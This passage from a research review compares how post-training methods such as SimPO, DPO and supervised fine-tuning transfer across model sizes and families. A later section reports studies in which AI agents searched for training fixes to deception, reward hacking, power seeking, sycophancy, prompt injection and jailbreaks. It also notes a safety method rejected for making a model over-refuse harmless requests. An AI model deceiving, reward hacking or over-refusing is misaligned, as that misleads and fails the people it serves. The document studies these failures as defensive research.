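| Llama-3-8B, base | 18.2 | 22.0 | +3.8 | +7.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 40.3 | 44.7 | +4.4 | +1.2 |

SimPO led in all eight comparisons, which is a better replication than most methods get, but the size of its lead varied. On Arena-Hard, the lead fell from 7.5 points on the base Llama to 1.2 on the instruction-tuned one. Judging by the published confidence intervals, that drop is about three standard errors, not counting variation between training runs. The cause could be the training stage or the data, because the instruction-tuned models were trained on their own answers and the base models on an existing dataset.

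SimPO also had more settings to tune. The search covered 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO but three values of β for DPO, with four learning rates for each method. However, R-DPO, a DPO variant that penalizes length, also had 12 combinations, and SimPO beat it by 3.6 to 4.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 in all four settings. Extra tuning therefore probably doesn't explain all of SimPO's lead over DPO.

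In July 2024, Meng and colleagues repeated the instruction-tuned Llama comparison, using a stronger reward model to pick the better and worse answers. SimPO led by 5.5 points on the length-corrected measure, but without the correction both methods won 47.5 percent of the time. They concluded that differences between algorithms shrink when the starting model is strong and the data is good.

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) also reports that SimPO beat DPO on instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Mistral, by 7.5 and 6.8 points on length-controlled win rate, although SimPO trailed by 1.2 points on another win-rate measure on Llama. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (January 2026) recommends SimPO as the default for most practitioners with moderate compute and reasonable data. That advice covers many more backbones and tasks than these experiments tested.

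### The same methods on four sizes of Qwen

In March 2026, Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, reported about 240 training runs that compared SimPO, DPO and other methods in one shared codebase. The backbones were instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. For the preference methods, the training pairs came from the models' own answers to GSM8K's training problems. Supervised fine-tuning used the dataset's reference solutions instead. These are the scores on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, in percent:

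| Backbone | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 19.56 | 33.97 | 33.97 | 26.08 | −7.89 |
| 1.5B | 31.16 | 54.36 | 49.08 | 38.67 | −10.41 |
| 3B | 10.69 | 18.35 | 14.44 | 6.90 | −7.54 |
| 7B | 75.82 | 76.42 | 83.85 | 85.82 | +1.97 |

In this table, DPO's gain over the untrained backbone falls from 17.9 points at 1.5B to 8.0 at 7B. SimPO's gain is positive at three sizes and negative at 3B. SimPO also ranks last among the trained methods at the three smaller sizes but first at 7B, which Li calls a complete ranking inversion driven by model scale.

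SGRPO, the best of the three versions of GRPO in the study, also changed rank relative to DPO, scoring 1.5 points below it at 0.5B and 8.9 points above it at 1.5B. Li suggests that the larger model wrote enough correct solutions to learn from. This fits how GRPO works, because a group of answers that are all wrong gives it no training signal. There were no GRPO runs at 3B or 7B.

### Does the reversal survive a different scoring rule?

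The 3B backbone has odd scores in the table. It is twice the size of the 1.5B model but scores a third as high before training. The scores above count an answer only if it appears in the expected format, and the 3B model rarely used that format. With a more flexible rule for finding the answer, the untrained 3B model scored 62.93 percent instead of 10.69.

Li also gives flexible scores for the trained models at three sizes. The 1.5B and 3B scores come from earlier runs than most of the scores above.

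| Backbone | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead over DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.57 | 49.81 | 43.06 | −6.75 |
| 3B | 44.28 | 42.91 | 40.56 | −2.35 |
| 7B | 80.29 | 84.99 | 80.97 | −4.02 |

Under this rule, SimPO trails DPO at every size, so their order doesn't reverse. At 3B, all three methods leave the model 19 to 22 points worse than it was before training, whereas under the strict rule, supervised fine-tuning and DPO improve it.

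Neither rule is clearly right. SimPO's 7B score is 4.9 points lower under the flexible rule, which is strange because that rule is meant to be more lenient. Flexible rules often take the last number in the output, so they can pick a wrong one if the model keeps writing after it has answered. If that is what happened, each model's higher score is the better guide to its ability. DPO and SimPO would then be roughly tied, at 85.0 and 85.8 percent.

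Another reversal in the same data is more robust because it holds under both the strict and flexible rules. Supervised fine-tuning beats DPO by more than 5 points at 1.5B under both rules, but at 7B DPO beats supervised fine-tuning by 7.4 points under the strict rule and 4.7 under the flexible one. One possible reason is that a weak model had more to learn from the reference solutions than a model that already solved three-quarters of the problems.

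### One run per method at 7B

Even the strict-rule result for SimPO is uncertain. Its lead of 1.97 points at 7B has an unpaired standard error of about 1.4 points from the test questions alone. Variation between training runs is unknown at this size because of a bug that Li discovered afterward. The software shuffled the training data in the same order whatever the seed, so runs with different seeds were exact copies. Li fixed the bug and retrained the main methods at 1.5B with three seeds each, and some at 3B, but did not retrain the 7B models, so each 7B score comes from one effective run. At 3B, DPO had two seeds, which scored 16.45 and 12.43 percent, and SimPO had one.

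Li updated all the weights of the smaller models but trained the 7B model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. When Li ran both kinds of training at 3B, the scores differed by at most 1.6 points. This makes LoRA a less likely explanation for the reversal, but the two kinds of training could still differ at 7B, where Li lacked the hardware for full training.

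LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full training, but Li used 0.000001 for everything. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore have gained only 0.6 points at 7B because it was undertrained. If so, the evidence for the better-supported reversal in the ranking would also be weaker.

The settings for SimPO itself are a bigger problem. Li describes using each DPO variant's published defaults, but ran SimPO with β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, while Meng and colleagues recommend a β between 2.0 and 2.5. This changes what the method aims for. The better answer's score exceeds the worse one's by γ when:

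difference in average log probability = γ ÷ β

In the original experiments this target was between 0.12 and 0.8. In Li's it was 5, which requires a typical token of the better answer to be about 150 times as probable as one in the worse answer. Meng and colleagues found that too large a margin makes a model's answers worse. SimPO may therefore have scored poorly on small Qwen models because of bad settings that happened not to hurt the 7B model, which was trained through LoRA. Tuning β and γ at each size would test this.

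The study also covers only one model family, Qwen2.5. Its models share much of their design and data, which helps to isolate the effect of size, but the study can't show whether the methods would rank the same way on small Llama models. The test also wasn't quite the same at each size, because the prompt for the 0.5B model had no worked examples and the prompts for the 1.5B and 7B models had eight.

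### Nineteen variants that did not beat DPO

At 1.5B, Li also compared plain DPO with 19 variants, using five seeds for each. After correcting for the 19 comparisons, only SimPO differed significantly from plain DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse. Li concludes that changing the loss function is worth about 1 point and that practitioners can safely use plain DPO.

The experiment could not have detected gains that small. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, so five runs per method give an 80 percent chance of detecting a gain of about 4 points, or more than 5 after the correction. The best variant, ORPO, scored 4.1 points above DPO, which would have been significant if it had been the only planned comparison. For 12 of the 20 methods, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds, apparently because of the same bug, so it is unclear what the spread in their scores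 measures.

No variant gave a large and reliable improvement at the settings tried, which is still useful to know when choosing a method for a small Qwen model. The result is weak evidence about which variant would perform best on a different backbone.

### Why a mathematics test can't overturn a chat result

The two studies measured different things, so these results are not a failed replication of SimPO. Meng and colleagues trained on general chat preferences and measured which answers a judge preferred, while Li trained on mathematics and checked whether the final number was correct. A method that makes explanations clearer could do better on the first test without improving on the second.

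Meng and colleagues' own models show this directly. They ran the four pairs of models from their chat comparison on GSM8K too:

| Backbone | Before preference training | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base | 28.13 | 21.76 | 22.21 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 40.49 | 40.33 | 35.25 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 46.32 | 38.67 | 31.54 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 68.69 | 49.81 | 50.72 |

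SimPO beat DPO on chat with every backbone. On mathematics, it scored slightly higher than DPO with two backbones and clearly lower with the other two, and both methods lowered the scores of all four models. SimPO's weak results on GSM8K were therefore visible from the start and are compatible with its lead on chat.

Li's results are evidence against the broader claim that SimPO is a better algorithm than DPO. To challenge the chat result itself, a team would have to train several sizes of Qwen on general preference data, tune both methods at each size, and test them on the original chat benchmarks.

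### The same code data on six backbones

Gains from ordinary supervised fine-tuning can also vanish or reverse when the backbone changes. In *How Code Helps Different Tasks?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six instruction-tuned models on Python problems with checked solutions. They sorted 35,974 problems into ten categories, such as dynamic programming and string parsing, and for each category trained a separate copy of each model on 1,706 problems. They then tested the models on code, mathematics and question answering.

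On three of the question-answering tests, which cover finance, law and medical calculations, Qwen2.5-7B gained an average of 1.85 points over its untrained backbone and Gemma-2-9B gained 1.95. Llama-3.1-8B gained 0.004 points, and Qwen1.5-7B lost 0.57. Each figure averages the ten category models from one seed. Llama's average was near zero even though five of its ten models improved. Including two science tests raises Llama's average gain to 0.55 points, so the difference between backbones depends partly on which tests are averaged.

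The clearest reversal came on GSM8K, after training on larger sets. Yu and colleagues scored these models twice, with answers limited to 256 tokens and then to 1,024. The table shows how much each score changed from the untrained backbone's score under the same limit.

| Backbone | Untrained score (256; 1,024) | 5,118 mixed problems (256; 1,024) | All 35,974 problems (256; 1,024) |
|---|---|---|---|
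| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.3; 91.1 | +7.9; −1.2 | +7.5; −2.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.2; 78.3 | +3.3; +2.4 | +6.0; +3.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72.3; 76.8 | −6.3; −6.6 | −23.1; −22.4 |

The mixed problems appear to help Qwen more than twice as much as Llama-3.1 with the short limit, but with the long limit Llama-3.1 still gains and Qwen loses slightly. The trained models wrote shorter answers, so Qwen's apparent gain probably came largely from finishing more answers within 256 tokens. Yu and colleagues did not record why each answer stopped and leave the cause open.

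The difference between the two Llama models holds despite both limits. They come from closely related releases and start with similar scores, yet training on all the problems helps the larger model and lowers the smaller one's score by more than 22 points. Both were trained with the same learning rate, which may have been too high for the smaller model. But a team that tested this recipe only on Llama-3.1-8B would not have seen the drop.

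Yu and colleagues also report that the best category of training code changes with the backbone, but the evidence is weak. On a medium-difficulty mathematics test, training on general implementation problems raised Llama-3.1's score by 7.6 points, while training on dynamic programming lowered it by 2.9. With Llama-3.2, implementation problems lowered the score by 1.9 points and dynamic programming raised it by 1.9. The test has only 105 questions, so the standard error of one score can be nearly 5 points, and the gap between the two categories on Llama-3.2 is about four questions. Even with Llama-3.1, dynamic programming did better than implementation problems on a harder test.

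### More attempts can change which model is better

The number of attempts per task matters as well as the backbone. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 base models with their developers' post-trained versions on tasks that require several steps of tool use. It measured single-attempt accuracy and coverage, the share of tasks solved at least once in up to 128 attempts (pass@k).

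The post-trained models were usually better on the first attempt, but many base models overtook them as the attempts increased. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the post-trained version of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model stayed ahead through all 128 attempts. With the 31-billion-parameter model, the base version took the lead after about three. These are the results for the larger model after 128 attempts:

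| Gemma 4 31B on WebShop | Base | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

Post-training made this model more consistent in both success and failure. The post-trained model solved a quarter of the tasks on every attempt, but it never solved many others that the base model sometimes solved. It is therefore the better choice for someone who can run only one attempt, while the base model is better for someone who can run many and reliably recognize a correct result.

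This compares released products, not one method applied at two sizes. Google has not fully disclosed how it trained the Gemma models, and the smaller and larger ones may have had different post-training. Oh and colleagues also gave the base models a helpful prompt and lenient tool-call parsing, but used each benchmark's default setup for the post-trained models because the extra help lowered those models' scores. That is a reasonable way to get the best from each model, but some of the difference may come from the different setups.

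Their summary measure, the sharpening tax, compares how much each model gains from extra attempts. At 128 attempts, one version of it was positive for 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The tax can be positive even when coverage hasn't fallen. If post-training raises first-attempt success from 10 to 50 percent and coverage stays at 60 percent, the tax is positive because extra attempts now add 10 percentage points instead of 50.

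### Which patterns could a ceiling explain?

Gains often shrink as backbones get stronger. In *Call Neighbours Yourself*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models to classify documents in a network, such as linked Wikipedia articles. The model sees short previews of neighboring documents and learns which ones to open. They used the same reward and data on five backbones, a 3-billion-parameter Llama and four Qwen models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. All five improved on both test networks, and the weakest model gained the most.

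A ceiling effect could produce this pattern. If a method removes 30 percent of a model's errors, it raises a score of 40 to 58 and a score of 70 to 79. The gain halves from 18 points to 9, even though the method removes the same share of errors. Chance adds to the pattern, because a backbone that scores unusually low before training will tend to show a larger gain afterward. Liu and colleagues connect the pattern to a limit of their method, which trains a model to choose neighbors but adds no knowledge of the world, so the backbone's existing knowledge caps its final accuracy. Comparing the share of errors removed on each backbone would help show whether the method does less for stronger models.

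They conclude that the improvement comes from their method and not from any one backbone. The five comparisons support this only for the whole training recipe, because each one compares a trained model with the untrained model. The comparisons also use each model's best checkpoint on questions tracked during training. The new part of the method is an extra reward signal for choosing useful neighbors. On Qwen3-4B, adding it to ordinary reinforcement learning raised the scores on the two networks from 69.5 to 75.1 and from 58.5 to 65.5. This is good evidence that the new part helps on that model, but the five-backbone comparison can't show whether its contribution also shrinks on stronger models.

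A ceiling effect could also explain why the methods in Li's study finished closer together at 7B than at 1.5B, since the 7B model started at 76 percent, which left less room for them to differ. It is a poor explanation for SimPO's smaller Arena-Hard lead on instruction-tuned Llama, where both methods scored below 34 percent.

A ceiling can shrink a lead to nothing, but it can't by itself reverse the ranking of two methods or make a trained model worse than its backbone. It can't explain the 22-point loss on Llama-3.2-3B, or the coverage that Gemma 4 31B lost on WebShop. It can explain at most part of Qwen2.5-7B's results on GSM8K. The untrained model's score of 91.1 percent with the longer limit left little room for improvement, but training on each of the five sets of code problems that Yu and colleagues tried lowered that score, by 1.2 to 2.6 points.

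## Alignment methods developed on one model and tried on others

Developers want to fix failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in future models, but they have to develop the fixes on models they already have. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellows program published two large studies in 2026 that bear on how well such fixes carry over. In both, AI agents searched for training methods on small open models, and the researchers then tried some of the methods on other models.

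### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. It stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They measured success by performance gap recovered (PGR):

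PGR = (student's score − weak teacher's score) ÷ (ceiling − weak teacher's score)

The ceiling is the score that the same strong model reaches when it trains on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 and the ceiling is 80, a student that scores 75 has a PGR of 0.75. If the ceiling were 90, the same score would give a PGR of 0.5. PGR can therefore differ between two backbones even when both gain the same number of points over the teacher.

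The teacher, Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, had to predict which of two chat answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days and reached 0.97. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked and the best method was chosen partly on its test scores.

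The team next tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding, retuning the settings but leaving the methods unchanged. According to Anthropic's news page on the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker on code. Switching to another base model could cause the same problem if the new model lacks an ability that the method needs.

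### No clear gain on Claude Sonnet 4

The team also adapted one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a different set of chat comparisons. The best configuration improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

This method corrects the teacher's labels before the student learns from them. It has the untrained strong model compare the answers under several prompts and in both orders, and records the preference margin, which is how strongly the model favors one answer. It then uses Bayes' rule to combine this margin with an estimate of how likely the teacher is to be wrong on each example. After training the student on the corrected labels, it repeats the correction using the student's predictions.

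Suppose the teacher, which is right 70 percent of the time, prefers answer A. If the strong model gives B a 90 percent chance of being better, the combined probability for A falls to 21 percent, so the label flips to B. If the strong model gives B only a 52 percent chance, that probability falls only to 68 percent, and the label stays A.

Wen and colleagues think this is what happened on Sonnet 4, where the base model's margins were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect the model had preferences that they failed to draw out because they only asked it for a one-letter choice. Letting it reason before choosing might produce stronger margins, but they did not try this. Their explanation fits how the method works, but the trial changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so it can't show that the base model was responsible.

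The two accounts also differ on which method the team tried. Anthropic writes that it was the agents' "most effective method", but the technical post names a method with a PGR of 0.78, well below the best one's 0.97. The technical post is probably right because it is more specific. If so, the trial gives no direct evidence about whether the best method would work on Sonnet 4.

### Ten failures, each on one small model

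The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covered more models. It had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tackle ten failures one at a time. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They proposed methods, trained a small model for about 30 minutes per method, and built on the results. They could not use benchmark data or answers from a stronger model.

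Each method's score was the geometric mean of the percentage of headroom it closed on three to five benchmarks. A geometric mean gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. For example, a method that closes 80, 80 and 5 percent of the headroom on three benchmarks has an ordinary average of 55 percent but a geometric mean of 32 percent.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, another version of the same paper, give the best scores on the small models and name the larger models on which they later tried a leading method for each failure:

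| Failure | Small model | Headroom closed | Larger model | Size ratio | Same family? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2.0 | Yes |
| Deception | Gemma-2-2B | 82% | Gemma-2-9B | 4.5 | Yes |
| Prompt injection | Qwen3.5-2B | 79% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2.0 | Yes |
| Jailbreaks | Phi-4-mini | 67% | Olmo-3-7B | 1.8 | No |
| Social bias | Olmo-3-7B | 60% | Phi-4 14B | 2.0 | No |
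| Privacy violation | Phi-4-mini | 57% | Phi-4 14B | 3.7 | Yes |
| Power seeking | Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | Phi-4 14B | 4.7 | No |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.2-3B | 40% | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7 | Yes |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% | Phi-4 14B | 2.0 | No |
| Sycophancy | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% | Qwen3.5-4B | 2.0 | Yes |

Reward hacking here means exploiting a proxy for a goal instead of doing what the user wants. Prompt injection means obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output. A jailbreak is a harmful request disguised to get past a model's safety training.

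### Did the methods work on the larger models?

For all ten failures, the larger model did better after training on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another over several turns of conversation and a judge scores the worst behavior. The trained larger models were at least as safe as the untrained ones.

The six tests within a family are weaker evidence than the number of successes suggests, because related models tend to respond alike to the same training. The other four methods were tried on models that were both larger and from a different family. The power-seeking method, developed on Llama and tried on Phi, had the largest size ratio of all the tests. The success of these four is good evidence that at least some of the methods don't depend on one developer's models.

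All these comparisons use the untrained larger model as the baseline. Chen and colleagues had better controls on the small models. For sycophancy on Qwen3.5-2B, they reran the search with only supervised fine-tuning allowed, though the agents could construct any data they liked. The best method closed 4.5 percent of the headroom. Also allowing a technique that trains the model to stay close to a frozen copy of itself raised this to 18.7 percent, and the unrestricted search reached 26.4 percent. Human researchers also proposed methods for seven of the failures. Their best idea for jailbreaks closed 10 percent of the headroom, compared with 67 percent for the agents' best. The paper reports neither comparison on the larger models, so simple fine-tuning or a human idea might have done just as well there.

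A method's side effects could also differ between base models. On the small models, all ten reported methods lowered scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, and five lowered them by 9.5 to 12 points. These methods passed the study's check for lost abilities because, with 200 test prompts, it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

### What stayed fixed when the model changed

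Chen and colleagues do not say, in the paper or its appendices, whether they retuned the hyperparameters for the larger models. Each method is a self-contained program that includes its settings, so the simplest procedure would have been to run the same program on the new model. Success would be more impressive with the original settings, because if they retuned, the methods may need fresh tuning on every new model.

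The same program can produce different training data when run on another model, because about three-quarters of the methods used answers written by the model being trained. For example, Gemma-2-2B often answers a factual question correctly when asked neutrally, then contradicts that answer when the user applies pressure. The method that closed 82 percent of the deception headroom collects the model's neutral answers and trains it to give the same answers under pressure.

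It then adds pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a planted statement is true. One prompt might claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia and ask the model to continue, while the other names Canberra. The model learns to correct the first and continue from the second, so that it doesn't contradict every statement it is given. It is also trained to follow harmless formatting instructions.

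If Gemma-2-9B generates its own answers, the training text suits this larger model, which avoids the mismatch that arose when Qiao and colleagues reused preference pairs from Llama. But the training data then depends partly on the model being tested. The deception method can only teach a model to stand by facts it already knows, and a model with more reliable knowledge will produce better training examples.

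### Are some failures easier to fix?

The best methods closed 82 percent of the headroom for deception and 40 percent for hallucination, but the agents worked on deception in Gemma and hallucination in Llama. With only one target model per failure, the table can't show whether deception is easier to fix than hallucination. Gemma might respond better to training, or Llama might have hallucinated less under a method developed on Gemma.

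Three of the failures were tested on the same model, Qwen3.5-2B. The best methods closed 96 percent of the headroom for reward hacking, 79 percent for prompt injection and 26 percent for sycophancy. Differences between models can't explain that spread, but the order might change on another model, and the benchmarks may not be equally hard.

The low combined score for sycophancy, 26.4 percent, also depends on the geometric mean. The method closed 67.7 percent of the headroom on one benchmark and 33.3 percent on another, so it must have closed only about 8 percent on the third.

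Chen and colleagues chose each target from the models that had enough room to improve on every benchmark, and took the one with the most room. That is sensible when the aim is to fix a failure that a model has, but it makes the figures a poor guide to how much the same method would help an average model. Comparing the ten failures properly would require searching for a fix to each one on all five small models, which is 50 searches instead of 10.

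### How picking the best of 150 methods inflates its score

For a typical failure, the agents scored roughly 150 methods, and the reported figure is for the best one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that selecting the best method biases the figure upward, as reporting the best of many tuning runs does.

If all 150 methods are equally good and chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will on average be about 8 points above the true value. In practice the methods differ, which reduces this overestimate. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be only about 2.3 points too high on average. Retraining the top-scoring method and testing it on new questions would remove this bias.

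The Petri audits suggest that ranking first means little for some failures. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, where lower is safer. The median method reduced this to 5.4 and the winner to 5.7, a difference well within the error of each score. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the median method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Luck is one possible reason, but Chen and colleagues suggest two others. The benchmarks may become uninformative at high scores, or the small models may already be about as safe as brief training can make them.

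A team that wants to use one of these methods on another model should probably try several of the leading ones, because the method that scored best on a small model may have been lucky or may suit that model especially well. Luck in training or scoring the small model should mostly disappear when the team trains a larger one, but some would remain if the team tested both on the same questions.

Another check is to repeat the whole search. Anthropic gives an average of 85 percent for deception across several runs, close to the 82 percent in the reported run, so the reported search was not unusually lucky. But the average has the same upward bias, because each run also picked its own winner.

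### Carrying a method over or searching again

Chen and colleagues also ran three searches on much larger models. These tested whether the agents could find a method that works on those models, whereas the tests in the table checked whether a fixed method works on a new model. A method found by a new search may have little in common with the earlier one.

Two of the searches ran on GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Each search used 12 agents for a week, with eight GPUs per agent. The agents tried to improve ten kinds of behavior at once, as measured by Petri. Only three of these (deception, sycophancy and concealing uncertainty) clearly match failures in the small-model study. The others included harassment, misinformation and child safety. The average audit score fell from 6.20 to 4.92 on GLM and from 6.54 to 4.30 on Qwen.

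The third search had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the best of more than 50 attempts closed 65 percent of the safety gap on the audit, using around 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8 closed 72 percent. This is promising for a developer that can run a new search for every model, but it doesn't show that a recipe found on Gemma-2-2B would work on Opus.

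A new search on the large model can even be the better choice. In the April study, methods based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on the small models, but Wen and colleagues think they might work on more capable ones. Agents that search only on a small model could therefore discard the method that would work best on the large one.

The larger searches also show why safety gains on each base model need to be checked against how often the model refuses harmless requests. On GLM, one submission scored 48.0 on the combined safety measure, more than twice the winner's 21.6, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it made the model refuse too many such requests. A team that tried a method on a new model without measuring these refusals could mistake a less helpful model for a safer one.

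To find out how specialized the methods are, a team could swap the winners of the GLM and Qwen searches and train each model with both:

| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Method found on GLM | Original winner | Transfer |
| Method found on Qwen | Transfer | Original winner |

If each method did best on the model where the agents found it, the searches would have produced specialized methods. If one did better on both models, it would be a good candidate to try on a third. We can't tell which is true from the original searches' scores, because each measures improvement over a different untrained model. The team should also repeat each search, since Chen and colleagues found that repeats of the small-model sycophancy search could differ by more than the 6-to-9-point gaps between the versions they were comparing.

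### One character-training recipe on three families

A more direct test is to apply one method to several model families from the start. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) did this in *Open Character Training* with methods that shape an assistant's personality and apparent values. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt 11 personas, including humorous, loving, sycophantic and deliberately harmful ones.

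The researchers wrote about ten first-person statements of character for each persona. Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts while following those statements, and the model under training answered the same prompts without them. DPO then trained the model to prefer GLM 4.5 Air's answers to its own. Next, the model wrote 10,000 reflections on its character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and it was trained on this text with supervised fine-tuning. The paper gives a single set of training settings for all three models.

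To measure the change, Maiya and colleagues offered each model two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told it to adopt one without saying which it had chosen. A judge inferred the choice from the model's reply to an ordinary user request. They repeated this 25,000 times with about 150 traits to rank the traits each model preferred to express. The average correlation between the three models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 afterward, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

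This is strong evidence that the recipe pushes different models toward the same character, but it is less clear which part of the recipe is responsible. All three models learned from GLM 4.5 Air's answers, so they could have become more alike partly by copying its version of each persona. GLM 4.5 Air was also the judge, and it might detect a trait more easily when the trait is expressed as it is in its own answers. Training with a second teacher would address the first problem, and using a different judge would address the second.

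Agreement between rankings doesn't measure how much each base model gained. Two models could have identical trait rankings even if one expressed its new character much more consistently. Comparing base models would require each model's results before and after training, preferably alongside results from a competing method such as a system prompt.

Erfanian and colleagues ran code-completion training on three model families. Before any adjustment for answer length, the training improved nearly every result across eight benchmarks. The exception was StarCoder2 on two versions of HumanEval, where it was already strong and its scores stayed about the same.

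Some safety methods have not shown gains on every model tested. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports that the sycophancy rate of Gemma-3-4B was 16 percent before training and 19 percent afterward (p = 0.71 for a reduction). In another comparison on the same model, the rate went from 20 to 19 percent. Neither result suggests that the training helped, but the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. With 100 questions, the rate would have had to fall from 16 percent to about 8 percent for the improvement to be significant.

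## Experiments that change the pretraining and keep the method fixed

When a method works on Qwen and fails on Llama, the pretraining data is a likely cause, but the two families also differ in tokenizer, architecture and length of training, and any of these could change how a model responds to post-training. Comparing one model from each family can't separate these effects. There is good evidence of code reasoning and contamination in Qwen, but researchers had to infer what was in the training data from the behavior of the finished models.

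A stronger test is to train two versions of a model that differ in one aspect of their pretraining, then give both identical post-training. If the method improves one version more than the other, the difference in pretraining is the likely cause. Researchers also have to measure both versions before post-training, because better pretraining can raise the final score without changing how much the method adds.

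Researchers have changed pretraining on very different scales, from adding a thousand examples to doing complete pretraining runs. More control requires more compute, so the best-controlled experiments tend to use the smallest models.

### Teaching Llama to backtrack

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, Qwen scored about 60 percent and Llama about 30.

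Before reinforcement learning, Qwen's answers showed four habits more often than Llama's did: checking results, backtracking when an approach fails, setting subgoals, and working backward from the target. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen habits a model already shows, so Llama may have shown these too rarely to benefit. To test this, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these solutions, a step they call priming, and then repeated the reinforcement learning.

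| Examples used to prime Llama | Score after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| No reasoning, or placeholder text of matching length | About 30–35% |
| All four habits | Level with Qwen or better |
| All four habits, but only wrong answers | Same as with the original examples |

The controls make this result convincing. Placeholder text didn't help, so longer answers alone can't explain the improvement. Wrong answers worked as well as correct ones, so Llama wasn't just learning correct solutions from Claude.

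Priming shows what a base model needs, but because it is a form of supervised fine-tuning, it doesn't show whether pretraining can supply that. Gandhi and colleagues therefore continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web text. One version of Llama trained on documents that showed the habits, and a control trained on documents that mostly lacked them. The researchers used Qwen-2.5-32B to rewrite both sets into the same question-and-answer format. After the same reinforcement learning, the first version performed about as well as Qwen, while the control improved little.

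Because a Qwen model rewrote both sets, imitation of Qwen's general style can't explain the difference. But documents that show backtracking may differ in other ways, such as difficulty. The only task was a game in which much of the skill is trying combinations and abandoning bad ones. The team expects other habits to matter in other kinds of work.

### Continuing Llama's pretraining on mathematics

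*OctoThinker* describes a much larger intervention on the same Llama model. The project first trained Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with identical GRPO setups. Qwen improved substantially, but Llama gained little and got worse on GSM8K. Llama's answers typically opened with an empty answer box, then repeated themselves until they reached the 4,096-token limit.

The team then tried mid-training, a further stage of pretraining on selected data. In one comparison, copies of Llama were each trained on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web text from different collections, followed by the same reinforcement learning. Before reinforcement learning, the copies trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro and FineMath-4plus differed only slightly. Reinforcement learning then improved the MegaMath-Web-Pro copy a lot, but the FineMath-4plus copy gained only marginally, and its answers again ran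 to the length limit. More mathematical text is therefore not enough by itself, and the quality of the text seems to matter.

In a longer run, checkpoints with 70 billion and 100 billion tokens of mid-training scored about the same before reinforcement learning, but the 100-billion-token checkpoint scored higher afterward. Two backbones with similar starting scores may therefore gain different amounts from the same method.

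The final recipe used 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then another 20 billion that included worked solutions. The team made three versions, with long solutions, short ones or a mixture. The 3-billion-parameter version with long solutions scored 25.8 percent on MATH-500 before any reinforcement learning, up from 7.4 percent. After reinforcement learning, it was level with Qwen2.5-3B, and the original Llama was well behind.

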